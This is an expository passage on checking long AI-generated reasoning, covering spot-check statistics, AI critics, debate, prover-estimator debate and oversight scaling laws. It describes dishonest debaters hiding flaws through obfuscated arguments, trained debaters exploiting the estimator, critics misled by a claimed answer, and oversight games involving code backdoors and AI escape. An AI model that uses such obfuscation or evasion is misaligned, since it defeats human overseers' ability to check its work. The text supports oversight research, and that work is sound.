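People who agree that an argument is wrong often disagree about where it goes wrong. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators independently scored 18 AI solutions to hard physics questions, written in numbered steps. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step.

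The layout of the reasoning matters too, and people may not prefer the layout that helps them most. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions in six formats, some with a planted error. Four of the formats were:

| Format | Chose it as their favorite | Located the planted error | False alarms on correct solutions |
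|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Each format received only 50 judgments, split between correct and faulty solutions, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The solutions also averaged fewer than four steps, so the study can't show how well people review solutions with 400 steps.

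Better interfaces can help people find errors. In the 2025 study *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, people found the exact wrong step 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph and 66.1% of the time with ordinary step-by-step text.

### What a spot check can find

An auditor who can't read everything can read a random sample. Suppose 5 of the 10,000 statements are wrong, and correcting any one of them would change the conclusion. If the auditor reads 500 statements, the chance of missing any given one of the five is 95%. The chance of missing all five is about 0.95⁵, or 0.77, so the auditor finds at least one only about 23% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to read about 4,500 statements.

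These figures assume that the auditor recognizes every error. An auditor who notices only half of them has about a 12% chance of finding one in a sample of 500.

If the auditor finds no errors in a random sample of 500 of the 10,000 statements, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (at 95% confidence), or nearly 60 wrong statements. Five decisive errors would be a rate of only 0.05%, so the sample could easily miss them all. Random sampling is therefore good for estimating how reliable the statements are overall, but poor at finding the few errors that matter most.

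The auditor could instead start with the statements that have the most influence on the conclusion. This works very well if the influence figures are right:

| How the auditor chooses 500 statements | Chance of finding an error if all five rank in the top 250 | Chance if all five rank below the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 23% | 23% |
| The 500 most influential | 100% | 0% |
| The 250 most influential, plus 250 at random from the rest | 100% | 12% |

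Financial auditors similarly give large invoices a higher chance of selection. But an invoice has its amount printed on it, whereas the influence figures for written theories would come from the same opaque network the reviewer is trying to check.

People couldn't easily supply the figures themselves. Lim and colleagues asked participants which step led most directly to the answer. Agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the format, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

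The auditor can measure each statement's influence by deleting it and asking the network the question again, without relying on the network's own report. For 10,000 statements, this takes 10,000 reruns but no reading. However, the test doesn't show how much a statement should affect the answer. If the network wrongly ignores a statement about a missing safety guard, deleting that statement changes nothing. Deleting statements one at a time also misses the influence of duplicates. If two entries report the loose fan cover, deleting either one has no effect, although deleting both would reverse the decision.

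### Dividing the work

Reviewers have much less to read if a theory consists of separate parts with few connections between them. Suppose 10,000 statements fall into 100 parts of 100 statements each, and any two parts affect each other only through a short, stated connection. Reviewers then have to check 495,000 pairs of statements within the parts and 4,950 connections between parts, which is a hundredth of the original work. A hundred reviewers could each check the pairs in one part in about two working weeks.

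The sparse causal graphs that Bengio and colleagues hope for would make review easier, but observations can connect otherwise unrelated parts. If one person reviews the fan and another reviews the shaft, both could do their work perfectly and still miss that the same noise is evidence about both.

Summaries that open into more detail let one person see the whole structure, much as users of the proposed Scientist AI could question any step of an explanation. If each summary covers ten items, the 10,000 statements need four levels of summaries. A reader who starts at the top and opens one item at each level reads about 40 texts, including ten of the original statements. This is efficient if the summaries show which branch contains the problem. Otherwise, the reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the group that contains a particular false statement.

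### Help from AI critics

An AI critic could read all 10,000 statements and point people to the doubtful ones. This should help most when people and AI systems make different mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, which included unsafe plans by AI agents, signs of deception and factual claims. Committees of three people working without AI help were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of items, the people were right and the model was wrong. Someone who always knew which to believe would therefore have been right 78% of the time.

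The AI assistance tested seems to have made it harder for people to catch the AI's mistakes. In one method, Sonnet suggested up to three answers with reasons, in random order. On questions Sonnet got wrong, the committees' accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it. In another method, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. On questions Gemini got wrong, accuracy was 36.2% without help and 21.8% with it. Help improved people's accuracy on the questions the models got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

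The comparison is observational, so the help may not have caused the whole difference. The raters were paid online workers, and a bearing specialist might be harder to mislead. Shi and colleagues tried to predict when to trust the people and when the model. Even the best rule for each setup did slightly worse, on average, than using the better of the two alone. An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), found a gain of only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone.

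AI critics can also judge an argument by its conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in 237 physics solutions. When the critics received the correct answer, they flagged many more of the solutions with wrong answers, but they did no better on the 24 that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Telling seven of the critics that a solution's wrong answer was known to be correct lowered the share of faulty solutions they flagged by 66 percentage points, to well below the share they flagged when given no answer. Such critics are least useful when nobody knows the right conclusion and people most need the reasoning checked.

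### Debate and obfuscated arguments

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way to check arguments too long for a person to read. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. They narrow the dispute step by step until a person can settle it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another claims that one function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to a library the function uses, and then to which version of that library is installed. The human judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

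Debate works only if the honest debater can find the mistake. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side can locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater says it has none, and splits this into the claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which without finding a factor, which is far harder. Whichever claim the debate turns to, the dishonest debater can split it again in the same way.

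Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate, because a judge might see that finding factors is much harder than following the test. In their experiments with human debaters, though, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. The honest arguments were also long, and an error in any step could have invalidated them. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims.

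An argument that the pump is safe to restart might have 1,000 steps, all of which have to be true. A critic may know from similar pumps that the conclusion is wrong. But if only one step is false and the critic has no idea which, a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *prover-estimator debate*, which is designed so that the critic doesn't have to find the false step. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on the chosen claim, and so on, until a person judges the last one. The prover gains points if it correctly predicted the direction of the estimator's error and loses points if it didn't.

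Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither AI can identify it. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover can therefore gain very little by hiding a flaw that it can't find.

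Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can, on average, avoid losing to a dishonest prover with comparable computing power. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only if its argument is *stable*. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε.

For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Overturning that majority would take errors in a quarter of the favorable studies, so ρ is 4. For an argument with 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100. If each step had a 1% chance of error and two errors never occurred together, the conclusion would always fail.

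The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, so instability makes it less useful but not less safe. The guarantees also weaken quickly as debates grow. An honest prover is guaranteed a reward of only 1 ÷ ρ^(d+1) in a debate of depth d, which is 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and d = 5. The bound on the estimator's computing includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q claims per round, which is about a billion for ten claims.

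The proof also assumes that the prover knows the right answer to every smaller claim in an honest argument and that the person's final judgments are right. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving adds that the two AIs must know about the same things, since otherwise the prover could use arguments that the estimator can't handle.

Even in this proof, an earlier version of the main theorem used a faulty definition of stability, which three of the co-authors found and corrected.

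Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but replied in the same discussion that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. It still can't handle arguments in which every step has to be right, because they are unstable. Barnes suggested that honest debaters might avoid the problem by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that enough independent evidence does make an argument stable, but we don't yet know whether a judge can recognize independence. For example, three log entries about the pump's guard look like three pieces of evidence, but two of them might be copies of the first.

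The AIs also have to learn to play the game well. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on training to bring the models close to an equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing its strategy. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained both roles on questions about long texts, and the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or make uninformative moves rather than reason truthfully. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can learn. But they started from a model with only a billion parameters, which sometimes failed to return a valid probability before training, so larger models might do much better.

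### When the overseer is much weaker

Oversight becomes less reliable as the gap in ability between overseer and overseen widens. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI models play four games in which one side tries to escape or deceive and the other tries to stop it. They measured general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to score about 9%.

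From these games, they estimated how well a chain of overseers would do, in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points, the chance that every step succeeds was:

| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the traitor in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden backdoor in code | 10.0% |
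| Preventing an escape in a simulated AI company | 9.4% |

The chances fall further as the gap widens. Debate did best partly because more capable judges were more accurate, while more capable debaters weren't noticeably better at misleading them. In the code game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the defender.

All the overseers were AI models, so the percentages don't apply directly to people. The debate result also comes from a simple version of debate without protections against obfuscated arguments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that debate has mostly helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not significantly improve on asking the weak judge directly.

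### Why piecemeal review works elsewhere

People successfully review physics, court decisions and large operating systems, even though nobody has read all of any of them. Each reviewer checks a small part, and the whole is usually reliable enough to use. This is the best argument that 10,000 statements may not be too many to review, but it depends on conditions that only partly hold for such a set.

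The redundancy that protects science from mistakes carries over fairly well to a Scientist AI. Several experiments usually support an important scientific result, so one mistaken paper rarely overturns it. Developers could require several sources of support for a Scientist AI's main conclusions wherever independent evidence exists. They could also publish the theories so that people with different knowledge and interests can look for mistakes, as opposing lawyers do in court. AI critics trained on similar data are a weaker substitute for these reviewers.

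People can correct these statements as errors show up in use, but only where failures are tolerable. Programmers overlook many bugs that users later find, and scientists discover errors when an experiment doesn't work. Factory operators can learn from pumps that stop unexpectedly, but catastrophes do too much harm to be an acceptable way of finding errors.

Software reviewers also have the advantage of reading the same code that the computer compiles and runs, so correcting a line normally corrects the behavior. When a neural network applies a written theory, correcting a sentence about bearings, for example, may change the scores in an unexpected way or not at all.

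Finally, piecemeal review takes time. Mechanics could spend years improving a fixed library of theories about bearings, but the Explainer in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design can write new statements for each question. Factory operators who want to restart a pump this afternoon can't wait years for people to review those statements.
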